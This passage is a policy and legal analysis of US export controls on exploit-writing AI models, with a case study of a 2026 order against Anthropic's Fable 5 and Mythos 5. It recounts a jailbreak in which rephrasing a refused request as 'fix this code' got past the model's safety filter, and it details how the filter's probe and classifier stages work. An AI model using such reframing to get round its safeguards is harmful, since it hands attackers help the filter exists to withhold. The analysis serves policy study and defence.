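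BIS received almost 300 comments and abandoned the draft. The United States then went back to the other members and won three changes in December 2017. The controls now covered "command and control" tools, which are more closely tied to malicious use. They no longer covered technical knowledge exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks, or products that only deliver ordinary software updates.

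The US rule appeared in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lets companies send these tools to most countries without a licence. Companies generally need one for many private buyers in places such as China and Russia, and for government buyers in a longer list of countries. They also lose the exemption if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's permission. The rule does not cover published software.

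BIS expected the rule to have minimal impact. In the existing trade categories it affected, 120 of 980 shipments in 2020 went to countries where the exporter would now need a licence. After eight years of negotiation, the government had a rule that defenders could accept, mainly because it did not restrict most of the trade.

### What happened to the spyware trade

The Wassenaar members were partly targeting commercial spyware, software that companies sell to governments to secretly read people's phones and computers. Some of these companies lost business. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016. In November 2021 the United States restricted exports of American technology to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, and lenders soon doubted that it could repay its debts. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its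 companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. In 2024 the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies behind Predator, a competing product.

These successes came mostly from action against particular companies, and many governments still found a seller. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted at least 74 governments that bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. Israel has its own export controls but isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The count doesn't show how many sales would have happened without any controls.

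The Cipher Brief's *The Likely Impact of New Guidelines on Corporate Cybersecurity* reports that critics had predicted that abusive governments would simply buy from countries outside the agreement. Spyware companies have also changed their names or moved to other countries. Still, spyware customers usually depend on the seller for new exploits as old ones stop working, so sanctions against the seller can hurt existing customers too. Controls on PGP could not affect people who already had a copy in this way.

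### The NSA's stolen tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Its release of 14 April 2017 included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. It could take over a vulnerable machine without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

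On 12 May, four weeks after the release, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June a second attack, NotPetya, began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. Both governments blamed the Russian military, and a former White House official estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

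Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. In Lohn and Jackson's curve, half of all systems get a patch within 100 days. At that rate, about a third would have had this one when WannaCry struck and about half by the time of NotPetya. These figures are rough, and the true share for Windows may have been higher. But NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

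The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group widely linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, the agency exposed these tools by using them, and better protection against theft would not have kept them from the group.

A stolen model can go on finding new flaws, whereas an exploit like EternalBlue loses much of its value as people install the patch. But EternalBlue was a small file that ran on an ordinary computer. The weights of a leading model are much harder to copy unnoticed, and running them at any scale requires expensive servers. State services could manage that more easily than most criminals.

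### How far the comparison with AI models goes

AI models most closely resemble earlier encryption and hacking tools in how easily they can be copied. Once PGP or EternalBlue was public, another copy cost almost nothing, and the same is true of model weights. Foreign suppliers matter again too, since Chinese developers already make capable models. The trouble over the 2015 draft rule suggests that controlling "hacking capability" by describing it in a rule could also restrict defenders, who need the same capability.

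Encryption is a misleading precedent in one respect. It mainly protects the person who uses it, so weakening it left the public less protected and let intelligence services read more. A model that writes exploits can also be used to harm people directly, which gives governments a stronger reason to restrict it than they had with PGP.

A leading AI model is also harder to replace than encryption software. A good programmer could use published mathematics to write strong encryption on a home computer, and many probably did, since there were 805 foreign encryption products. Far fewer people have the chips to train a leading AI model, so a substitute should take longer to appear.

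The other big difference is that the developer of a closed model can switch it off, which the State Department could not do to a program that had already left the country. After a shutdown, attackers keep any exploits the model has already written, but they can't ask it for new ones.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither its ability to cut off access nor the scarcity of chips does much to keep the model from hostile actors. A government that tried to withdraw an open-weight model with Mythos-level abilities would have little more chance of success than the US government had of stopping the spread of the encryption program PGP when it investigated the program's author, Phil Zimmermann.

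## Legal analysis: what US export law can reach

In the 1990s the US government could stop Philip Karn from exporting his encryption code because it was on a diskette that he had to send abroad. A customer in Poland who uses a closed AI model receives only its answers, while the weights stay on a server in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that export controls traditionally assume an item moves from one country to another, but here only access to a capability crosses the border. Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers such access.

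### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to nearly everything located in the United States and to American items anywhere in the world. An item covered by the EAR needs a licence only if another provision requires one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines two kinds of export that matter for AI. The first is sending an item out of the country by any means. The second, called a deemed export, is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. It does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or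 source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. "Technology" means, roughly, information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

| | Sent to someone abroad | Shared with a foreign national in the United States | Once published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Export | Deemed export | Outside the rules, except some encryption code |
| Weights | Export | Probably a deemed export | Outside the rules |
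| Use of a hosted model | Disputed | Disputed | Not applicable |

Source code is the easiest case but matters least, because a foreign actor who got a developer's programs for training and running a model would still need a great many chips to produce the weights.

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a model's weights fit export controls most clearly because they are the technology itself. One could object that weights are as unreadable as object code. If a court agreed, a developer could give the weights to a foreign employee in California without a licence, although sending them abroad would still be an export.

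A control on closed weights would affect few people. Customers never receive the weights, so Rozenshtein expects the burden to fall on the developer's foreign staff, possibly including researchers who could repair a weak filter. The control would also do little against theft, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement.

### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of certain closed models to the control list as entry 4E091 and left out models whose weights anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The E marks the entry as technology, which suggests BIS did not regard weights as object code.

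Four months later, in May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, when Commerce wanted to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had no usable list entry for weights, and it had never had one for the use of a model.

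### Why published weights are out of reach

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the export regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. Once a model's weights are published this way, anyone can pass them on without an export licence under these rules. The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to Lawfare. That licence lets people copy and share the files freely.

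In August 2026 the exclusion had only two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame, even if they are already on the internet. Commerce might argue that the weights of a model that can write exploits are more like the gun files than like a textbook, and add a third exception. It could then act against American websites that host the weights, but copies on foreign servers would remain. An earlier article on Just Security predicted that export controls on open models would be porous and would disrupt innovation, two problems that the encryption controls also had.

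Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might also have let Anthropic avoid the June order, because Fable 5 was sold to the public. This seems doubtful, because although the public could pay to use the model, nobody outside Anthropic could obtain its weights or pass them on.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered similar questions about cloud computing three times before the June order. In January 2009 it concluded that renting out computing capacity for customers to run programs is a service that falls outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user (BIS 2009). Providers therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality. In January 2011 BIS decided that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who could access customers' controlled technology (Nixon Peabody 2011).

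The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the case of a hosted model. It considers a foreign customer who uses all the features of a program on an American server without downloading it. The customer sends in data and gets processed data back, and BIS found no export of software. A chatbot works in much the same way, with the prompt as the data. Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry have relied on the three BIS opinions, which were still on the agency's website at the end of June 2026.

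The opinions leave Commerce some discretion. BIS added in 2014 that there "may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain when. In 2009 it warned that different facts might lead to different duties. The provider in that case could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer supplies the model and can read users' requests.

Harvard Law Review nevertheless calls treating access as a release "a considerable stretch". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

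Commerce would probably reply that access could eventually reveal the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, which engineers can do, though slowly and with difficulty. The rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because sending them object code is an export, but a hosted service doesn't send them the object code. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so it would be a better reason to restrict bulk use than to stop a hospital from checking its own software.

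Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which the model's answer is itself the export. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might count as technology, and the developer has certainly sent it. The 2021 rule on intrusion software already controls some such tools. But that rule allows exports to most countries without a licence, so the theory would probably support controls on certain users and answers, not a ban on all foreigners. Harvard Law Review adds that the June letter named the two models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to build.

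Under this theory, the legal case for a ban depends partly on how well the safety filter works. If the filter reliably blocks such answers, Commerce has little to control. Rozenshtein expects Commerce to defend a blanket ban as a precaution in case the filter fails.

### The is-informed letter

Commerce imposed the June restriction through an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it. Officials normally make a regulation by publishing a draft, inviting comments and issuing a final version, a process that took more than six years for intrusion software. BIS can skip these steps with a letter because existing regulations already let it inform companies individually.

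BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security, and broader public rules often followed. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, requiring a licence for any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Acting quickly helps when a capability spreads in months, but secrecy makes Commerce's letter hard to check. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Commerce for its legal basis, technical evidence and criteria for lifting the restriction. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. If those models did, the first two of the six conditions had already failed.

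### Section 744.22: military intelligence

The letter relied partly on paragraph (b) of the EAR's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. This paragraph lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence service of certain countries, or support its weapons. The countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Officials presume they will refuse the licence.

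Section 744.22 addresses only some of the hostile actors who might want Fable 5, because the definition of a military-intelligence user is narrow. It covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. It does not cover civilian spy agencies, which come under a different section, or ordinary ransomware gangs.

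Commerce can argue that it had to restrict everyone because intelligence officers use false identities. A GRU officer could open an account from Germany, so a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for fearing diversion to foreign military intelligence, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented. All use by all foreigners also seems too broad to count as "specific exports". The GRU officer could also claim to be American, so a ban by nationality would still depend on the identity checks that the developer already needs for vetted access.

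### Section 4817: emerging technology

The letter also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Under the statute, several federal agencies first identify technologies that are essential to national security, in a process that must include public notice and time for comments. Commerce then controls those technologies.

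Section 4817 allows control by letter, but on a plain reading only for technology that has gone through the agencies' process. The House members asked whether Commerce followed that process for the two models. If it did not, Commerce will struggle to defend the letter under this section, however dangerous the models are.

Under section 4817, the agencies must also consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology and whether controls limit its spread. The officials who controlled encryption exports could ignore foreign substitutes. An equivalent foreign open-weight model would be strong evidence that a control on the American one would achieve little.

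Section 4817 also bars Commerce from controlling certain material that sanctions law protects, including "informational materials". Harvard Law Review describes this protection as one the EAR lacks, but section 4817 refers to the same provision and so applies it to controls made under that section. A model that writes exploits does not much resemble protected materials such as books and films, although its answers are text.

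Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, raised this point when it sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It also argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Such cases can end without settling the law. Bernstein lost his standing to sue when the government relaxed its encryption rules, and lifting the restriction on Fable 5 could have the same effect on Legion's case.

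When Commerce eased the restriction on Mythos 5 on 26 June, it kept its legal position that access to a hosted model is an export. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for named organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports".

### Where export law still has a grip

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The regulations suggest where some of these might be.

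An American developer's model weights are subject to the EAR until they are published, so Commerce could try to require a licence before the developer posts them. A judge might see that as requiring official permission to speak, the objection that Bernstein raised. The requirement would not apply to a Chinese developer that trained its own model and publishes it from China.

US export law also reaches chips. They are physical goods, so it is usually clear what crosses the border, but a foreign developer can rent time on chips in an American data centre without importing any. The 2009 opinion puts such rentals outside the EAR. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still before Congress at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power. The bill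 is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

Commerce can also restrict the work Americans do for foreign services, even when they export nothing. The 2009 opinion warned cloud companies that they could not knowingly help to build missiles or chemical and biological weapons, even through a service outside the EAR. The 2018 Act extended this kind of control to work for foreign military-intelligence services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added this to its rules in 2021. The bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed extending the restrictions to more military and intelligence users.

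These rules seem to fit hosted access better than the deemed export rule does, because Commerce would not have to show that an answer releases a model's technology. Their weakness is that they depend on what the developer knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company cannot ignore obvious signs. But a competent intelligence service with a convincing front company would give few such signs.

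Commerce could write a public rule that controls models by what they can do. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary class on the control list, which would let BIS publish a technical threshold that applies to every developer. A threshold would be fairer than a letter to one company, but it would not settle whether access to a model is an export, and officials would have to revise it as ordinary models improved.

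### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that relied on developers' cooperation. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies were also to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing a model. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the government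 would get access to covered models up to 30 days before their wider release.

The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Commerce still imposed a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act. The order and the requirement are probably legally compatible, since a president can decline to create a new power in an order without cancelling powers Congress gave to a department. But a developer entering the voluntary review now faced the possibility of an is-informed letter.

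On 26 June another AI developer announced that it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" towards broader release within weeks. Unlike an export control, a request like this can delay access for American criminals as well as foreign ones. It also avoids the dispute over hosted access, because the developer restricts its own service. But it works only if the developer agrees, and a developer in another country has much less reason to do so.

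## A case study: the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the US government several times that it would release Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Three days after the release, the Commerce Department restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less filtered version for vetted organisations.

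Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also describes a dispute over Project Glasswing that the Washington Post had reported. The administration approved 111 more organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecoms firm soon after the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

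### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon researchers found a way past the filter while testing Fable 5, and they told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

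Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived soon after 5 p.m. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

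### Why Americans lost access too

Commerce required a licence for users abroad and foreign nationals in the United States, but it did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Americans at home could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It was already keeping its best models from adversary countries, which is easier because an internet connection shows roughly where a user is. The connection does not distinguish a German engineer on a work visa in Texas from an American colleague.

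More notice might not have helped much. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product for hundreds of millions of people. The company's later Cyber Verification Program checks photo ID only for people who apply for extra access. Checking every customer's citizenship would be a far larger job, and spies would have the most reason to borrow or forge documents.

Lutnick may have expected this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If so, Commerce used a rule about foreigners to cut off Americans too. For about 18 days, even the American criminal in Ohio, whom an export control would not normally affect, lost access to the models, as did American defenders. The NSA, which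 was using the latest Mythos model, was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon would not discuss its finding. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps such conversations private.

Anthropic showed the research paper to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, and much of what the public knows comes from her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

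*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could submit somebody else's code and use the patches as a list of weak points. Moussouris does not dispute that attackers and defenders need the same ability, but she argues that a filter that blocks such requests makes the model worse at defence, because defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day.

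Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon paper. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. An American export control could withdraw seven of the eight, but not Kimi.

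Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it had a product off the market. Its post does not give the prompts or the number of attempts. Moussouris independently supports Anthropic's description of the technique but does not report running the comparison herself.

The comparison also leaves out harder flaws. In its first statement, quoted by DIGIT, Anthropic called the flaws in the demonstration minor, relatively simple and already known. Weak and strong models will score alike on easy flaws. If "fix this code" also led Fable 5 to repair flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, the technique would have given attackers a new capability. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no unique Mythos-level ability. That is a fair account of what the researchers demonstrated, but only a test on harder code could show whether the technique can expose such an ability. Kahn adds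 that the technique, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock Mythos's ability to chain several flaws into a complete attack.

The government has given much less public evidence for its side. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not describe the results. Another official said that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. That claim concerns what the underlying model can do, whereas Anthropic's test concerned what got through the filter. On 3 August, five senators were still asking in a letter what standards the administration had used (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

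The filter may not have been officials' only worry. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If the report is right, a better filter on Fable 5 would not have solved that problem.

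### The settlement

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. According to the US official cited by Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already fixed the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, judged the changes inadequate and got Anthropic to make more.

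On 26 June Commerce let about 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Commerce was now approving organisations instead of checking each person's nationality, roughly as Glasswing had done from the start. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to return to Glasswing's foreign partners.

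By then Anthropic had built one new safeguard and made several promises:

| What the government obtained | What it involves |
|---|---|
| A new classifier | Blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's count |
| Early access | Government testers get major new models and their safeguards before release, with Anthropic staff to help |
| Faster warnings | Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them |
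| Joint research | Anthropic provides teams and computing power for government testing |
| A common standard | Anthropic helps to write voluntary security and testing rules for all leading developers |

The 99% figure applies to only one technique. If up to 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times could have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 blocked requests should attract attention. The company admits that the classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, as Moussouris had predicted.

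Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considers them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, the company CAISI had tested, made this assessment public. It is in some tension with the official's account of rejected fixes, although testers can consider a filter strong and still want a particular weakness fixed.

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily people can discover it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique would score low on what it adds to existing tools. It would probably score high on ease of discovery, because programmers type "fix this code" all the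 time.

### The case that the order failed as a barrier

Michael Aaron Cody argues in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the order did little for security because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, though less often. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. The order is very unlikely to have caused that release, since training a model takes far longer than a day, but GLM-5.2 gave attackers another option, which Commerce could not withdraw.

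The theory section's formula gives a similar answer. Attackers could already use other models for the work in Amazon's report, so removing Fable 5 had no security benefit there. An attacker who needed Fable 5 for something harder and had no alternative lost access for about 18 days. But that attacker would also have needed a better jailbreak than Amazon's, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

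Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter against the order. By 16 June it had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good". This goes further than Anthropic's position. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at these tasks than any other model, and argues only that Fable 5's filter stops the public from using the extra capability. Defense One reports that the signatories also wanted developers to have time to fix a problem before the government acts.

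The order harmed defenders, but probably not by much. Glasswing's American partners lost Mythos 5 for 14 days. If defenders normally repair half of their remaining flaws every three months, they repair about 10% in two weeks. The actual loss was smaller than that, because they could keep repairing flaws with other tools. A longer order would have done much more harm.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, criticised Anthropic and then the government. On 13 June he accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two weeks later, after the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay a model, he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President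 George W. Bush, objected in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that the bureau which stopped the two models has a permissive policy on selling high-end AI chips to China. Chinese developers need chips to build a substitute, so the two policies work against each other.

### The case that it worked as leverage

Hoefer gives the best argument for acting as Commerce did. If a government waits for proof that a model gives attackers something they don't already have, the capability may spread in the meantime, and nobody can take it back. If officials fear irreversible harm, it can make sense to restrict first and investigate afterwards. Hoefer does not endorse this approach and warns that it could justify controls on nearly any leading model.

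The order changed how Anthropic behaved. The company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but within two days of the order its engineers were in Washington, and within three weeks the government had the new classifier and the promises. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be difficult while the government could switch off its best product at will.

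The order also affected OpenAI, which limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners on 26 June and said it did not want such government reviews to become the long-term default. A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the letter amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not defy the White House.

It is harder to say how much of this the government would have obtained without the order. Anthropic had been giving official testers early access for nearly two years, and the executive order of 2 June already aimed to get developers to do so voluntarily. Anthropic might also have closed the gap in its filter unprompted, although a source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated. The clearest gains are probably speed and a credible threat. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that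 Commerce keeps the power to restrict access again.

### How allies reacted

At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and promised more money for French developers in case cooperation broke down. He also explored giving allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) treated the order as a step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services.

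France has not been a source of the attacks that Lutnick feared, yet French hospitals and banks lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. The lasting harm may be that such customers choose another supplier next time. The evidence for this is weak so far. The five senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI developer under US trade restrictions, which they did not name, roughly doubled after the order, but investors may have had other reasons to buy. Use of open Chinese models was also rising in late June, but Axios linked this to customers' efforts to cut costs.

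### What one case can and cannot show

The episode is good evidence about the third of the six conditions, the ability to sort users by identity. A leading developer could not separate Americans from foreigners in an afternoon, but Commerce and Anthropic approved about 100 organisations in two weeks. The episode also shows how fast a government can remove a closed model once the developer complies, whereas nobody could have switched off an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 by 10 p.m.

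The case provides very little evidence about whether the order prevented any attacks. The two sides argued about what an attacker might do with Amazon's technique, not about an actual attack. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and nobody can observe what hostile actors would have done with it during the next 18 days. Anthropic and the administration had also been quarrelling for months, so it is hard to tell how Commerce would treat a developer it trusted.

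Amazon's technique was also a mild test. If its researchers had found a universal jailbreak that let anyone run complete attacks with Fable 5, shutting the model down for 18 days while Anthropic repaired the filter could have been well worth the disruption. The likelihood of someone finding such a jailbreak depends on how well the filters resist people who spend weeks trying to break them.

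## Controlled tests: how well safety filters hold

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it asked several outside teams, including the UK's AISI, to try to break the model's safety filter. Their results provide evidence on the fourth of the six conditions, that filters hold against persistent attackers. Whether the filter held depended a good deal on who was trying to break it and whether they wanted one forbidden answer or a complete attack.

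### How the filter handles a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage filter. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If a conversation looks suspicious, the system sends it to a classifier, which is a separate language model, and uses both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic presumably uses two stages because running the classifier on every conversation would be slow and expensive.

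The filter reacts to the model's answers as well as the user's requests, so it sometimes acts only after the work has begun. In one test, the model tried to write exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. An attacker might therefore get some useful work from the model before the block.

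When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. Opus 4.8 can still help with some hacking, but it is far worse than the unfiltered Mythos 5 at hard exploits. In a test on a past version of the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. The filter therefore serves mainly to withhold the extra ability that Mythos 5 has over Opus 4.8.

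Refusal training and after-the-fact monitoring back up the classifiers. Anthropic now keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models of similar ability, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. These records may reveal an attacker who split a task across many conversations, and Anthropic can then ban the account, though it can't undo the answers the model already gave.

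### The safety margin and false alarms

When Fable 5 came back online in July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended response of Fable 5's filter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Trial attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
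| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malicious software | Allow |

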